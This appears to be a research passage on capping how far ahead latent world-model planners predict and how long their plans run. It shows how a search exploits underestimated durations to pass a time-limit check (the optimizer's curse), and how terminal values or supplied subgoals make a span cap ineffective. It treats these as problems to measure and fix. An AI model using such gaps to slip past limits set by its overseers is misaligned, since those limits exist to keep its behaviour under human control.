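The third jump accounts for 40 of the 50 steps by which the replay exceeds the head's estimate, but all the unfinished runs got stuck on the fourth. The plan therefore seems to have two separate problems. The head may be wrong, the controller may be slow, or a waypoint may be out of reach, and a few more tests can distinguish these causes:

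| Test | Wrong head | Slow controller | Unreachable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded jumps of known length | about the recorded time | longer than recorded on most jumps | about the recorded time |
| Encode the actions from the 52-step jump and give them to the head | still far below 52 steps | close to 52 steps | not applicable, because no jump was completed |
| Raise the time limit, then try a stronger controller | little change | stuck runs finish, and finish sooner with the stronger controller | runs stay stuck with both |

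Suppose the controller takes only 5% longer than the recordings on recorded jumps, and the head outputs 50 steps for the actions from the third jump. The head can then estimate the duration of a long movement from real actions, so its estimate of 12 steps most likely came from the search choosing a macro-action that doesn't correspond to the movement the jump requires. The probe avoided that error because it didn't take the macro-action as input.

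The fourth waypoint is reachable from some states, since 30 runs got there. The other ten runs may have passed the arrival test for the third waypoint in a worse position, perhaps on the wrong side of an obstacle. To check whether a stuck run could have reached the fourth waypoint, the researcher can restore the simulator state at the start of its fourth jump and try many action sequences. If one of them arrives, the controller failed to find a route that exists. If none does, the waypoint is probably unreachable from that state, although a finite search can't prove it.

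Restored states can also show where the probe's error comes from. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) restored 64 starting states for each task and ran 300 action sequences from each. They ranked the sequences by the latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, then ranked them again using encodings of the actual outcomes. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, using actual outcomes raised the correlation with the true physical ranking from 0.19 to 0.63, so much of the error came from the predictions. On a cube-moving task, the correlation was near zero for both rankings, which suggests that the latent distance itself was the problem.

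A timing version of this test would apply the probe to the states the replay reached. If the probe's estimate for the third jump rose from 37 to about 52, the error would come from the predicted waypoint. If it stayed at 37, the error would come from the probe or the latent representation.

### A search favours plans whose time it underestimates

The invented plan would pass a 100-step limit by both the head's estimate and the probe's, but more than half of its replays take longer. Such underestimates are especially likely for plans chosen by a search.

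Suppose a planner considers 1,000 candidates that all take the same true time $T$. Each estimate is $T e^{\varepsilon_i}$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. About two thirds of the estimates fall between 74% and 135% of the truth. But the lowest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is $-3.24$ on average, so

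$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \varepsilon_i\Big] \approx -3.24 \times 0.3 \approx -0.97, \qquad e^{-0.97} \approx 0.38.$$

The shortest estimate is typically about 38% of the truth, and a plan that takes 200 steps appears to take 76. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse with more candidates and larger errors:

| Candidates | Shortest estimate, error of 0.1 | Shortest estimate, error of 0.3 |
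|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the truth | 100% of the truth |
| 10 | 86% | 63% |
| 100 | 78% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 31% |

A thousand candidates is realistic. For each plan, Farebrother and colleagues sample 256 subgoal sequences in their mazes and 1,024 in their cube tasks.

Most planners look for the plan that best reaches the goal, not the shortest one, but a time limit creates the same problem. Suppose 900 of the candidates are short and the other 100 take 200 steps but score better because they get closer to the goal. With a limit of 100 steps, a long plan passes only if its estimated duration is less than half the true one, which happens about 1% of the time. The check therefore catches about 99% of long plans, but in about 65% of searches at least one of the 100 passes, and the planner chooses a plan that exceeds the limit.

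Assuming that the errors are independent is pessimistic. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the search could not favour the worst errors, although the limit would still be too loose. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the shortest of 1,000 estimates is about 65% of the true duration, compared with 38% for independent errors. Min and colleagues similarly divide the error in predicted latent states into a part shared by all candidates from one start and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Whether timing errors follow the same pattern remains to be tested.

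Ren and colleagues show how badly a search can exploit an error, though their error affected distance to the goal, not time. In a stress test in the two-room task, they made unusually large random changes to the candidate actions. The model scored the commands as given, while the environment clipped them to its permitted range. The candidates included a successful plan in 1,775 of 1,800 cases, but the search selected one in only 878. Many failures involved collisions with walls. When the researchers clipped the commands before scoring them, success at the longest distance rose from 69% to 91%, with replanning allowed in both cases.

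### Remedies and their costs

A planner can apply the limit to an upper quantile of each plan's duration instead of a central estimate. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the 95th percentile is 1.64 times the estimate. Using it raises the lowest figure from 38% to 62% of the true duration, which is still too low. For 95% confidence that none of the 1,000 candidates exceeds its bound, the planner can use each candidate's 99.995th percentile, or 3.2 times the estimate. A 100-step limit would then admit only plans with estimates below 31 steps, and would reject about 94% of plans that really take 50 steps. A conformal bound at that level would require about 20,000 past plans.

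Checking only the chosen plan with a second method takes less computation, because that method times just one candidate. If its errors are independent of those that influenced the search, selection doesn't bias its estimate. A probe is a poor check on a duration head if both were trained on the same recordings. If their errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.8, the probe's estimate would still be about 46% of the true duration on average. A simulator replay is more independent, but may be too slow for a robot to run at every replanning step.

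The planner must not keep proposing plans until one passes the second check. In the earlier example, an independent check with the same accuracy would wrongly pass a 200-step plan about 1% of the time. If the planner can submit ten such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. Limiting the number of attempts controls this risk, but the agent then needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, if every attempt fails.

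Another remedy is to compute the conformal ratios of measured to estimated time only from plans that the search selected. In the example, these ratios would average about 2.7 instead of about 1, and 95% of them would fall below 3.2. The resulting bound is the same as the one that covers all 1,000 candidates, but it needs a few hundred replays at most, because every replay tests a selected plan. The researcher must keep the number of candidates the same and apply the time limit while collecting the plans, because the limit affects which plans the search selects.

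Searching fewer candidates also reduces the bias, but may make the agent worse at its task. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) tested HWM with four planning budgets on two-room goals 100 steps away, and HWM's success rate rose from 7% to 33% as planning time increased.

More accurate estimates also help, as long as they are accurate on the states the planner scores. On the original LeWorldModel weights, Singh's probe had an average error of 10.4 steps for pairs of encoded frames and 18.0 steps for pairs in which one latent came from the predictor. Training on both kinds of pair reduced the errors to 7.4 and 8.2 steps. Yet the planner reached only 34% of distant goals when it scored plans with this improved probe, compared with 70% using decoded positions, perhaps because the search proposed actions unlike the recorded ones.

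### Consequences after the plan ends

A limit on span restricts how far ahead the planner predicts, but later events can still influence its choice if the plan's score includes a terminal value. The terminal value estimates how good the last predicted state will turn out to be.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 may plan at most 60 steps ahead and compares two 50-step plans. One ends with a reward of 3. The other ends with the agent holding a key that will earn a reward of 100 after another 300 steps. Discounted to the end of the plan, that later reward is worth $100 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 4.9$, so an agent with an accurate terminal value picks up the key. Without a terminal value, the key plan scores zero and the agent takes the reward of 3. Both plans satisfy the 60-step limit, but choosing the key depends on a reward 350 steps away.

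In THICK Dreamer, Gumbsch and colleagues use a learned value of this kind, called a critic, to help train the agent's policy. Farebrother and colleagues get a similar effect without a separate critic, through the open-ended last policy in their plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, events after step 60 carry 55% of the weight in the score. A discount factor of about 0.95 would reduce that share to 5%.

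Singh's results show how much a terminal value can matter. The planner looked 25 steps ahead in every test and used the same world model. It reached 26% of the goals that lay 100 steps along a recording when it scored plans by latent distance to the goal, and 98% when it used the probe's estimate of the steps remaining. Typical trips took 24 to 49 steps, so many of these goals were beyond the end of the plan, but by no more than about the plan's length. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result in the same kind of task, where most planners came close to perfect success at a 25-step horizon once they had a learned value function.

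*Time-to-Goal* (2026) presents another planner that scores plans by the predicted time remaining, averaged over the last few predicted states. Such a planner estimates both how much time the plan covers and how much time remains from its end to the goal. Capping the time the plan covers does not limit the time remaining after it.

If the score has no terminal value, the cap limits what the score counts. THICK PlaNet, the version of THICK that searches over jumps, adds up the predicted rewards along the plan until the last jump, so later rewards don't count. HWM has no learned terminal value either, and uses only the distance from its last predicted state to the goal. That distance can still lead the agent towards a goal beyond the plan's end, but it is often a poor guide when the route involves a detour.

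*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) gives evidence that a short horizon can limit planning. On sixteen simulated robot tasks, the study replaced a learned world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Planning still failed when the target lay beyond the planner's five-step horizon. Replanning from new observations helped a little, and nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration helped most.

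Subgoals can therefore also make a cap ineffective. A planner that looks five steps ahead can carry out a long strategy if a person or another model supplies a suitable sequence of targets. In a two-level planner such as HWM, capping the low-level search does not change how far ahead the agent plans, because the high-level search chooses the waypoints.

Designers who want to keep a terminal value can train it to count rewards over only a fixed number of further steps. A 40-step plan followed by a 20-step value then covers events up to 60 steps away. To test such a limit, a researcher can change only what happens in the environment after step 60, retrain the value function and check whether the planner still chooses the same plan. In the example with the key, moving the reward of 100 from step 350 to step 700 should not change the plan.
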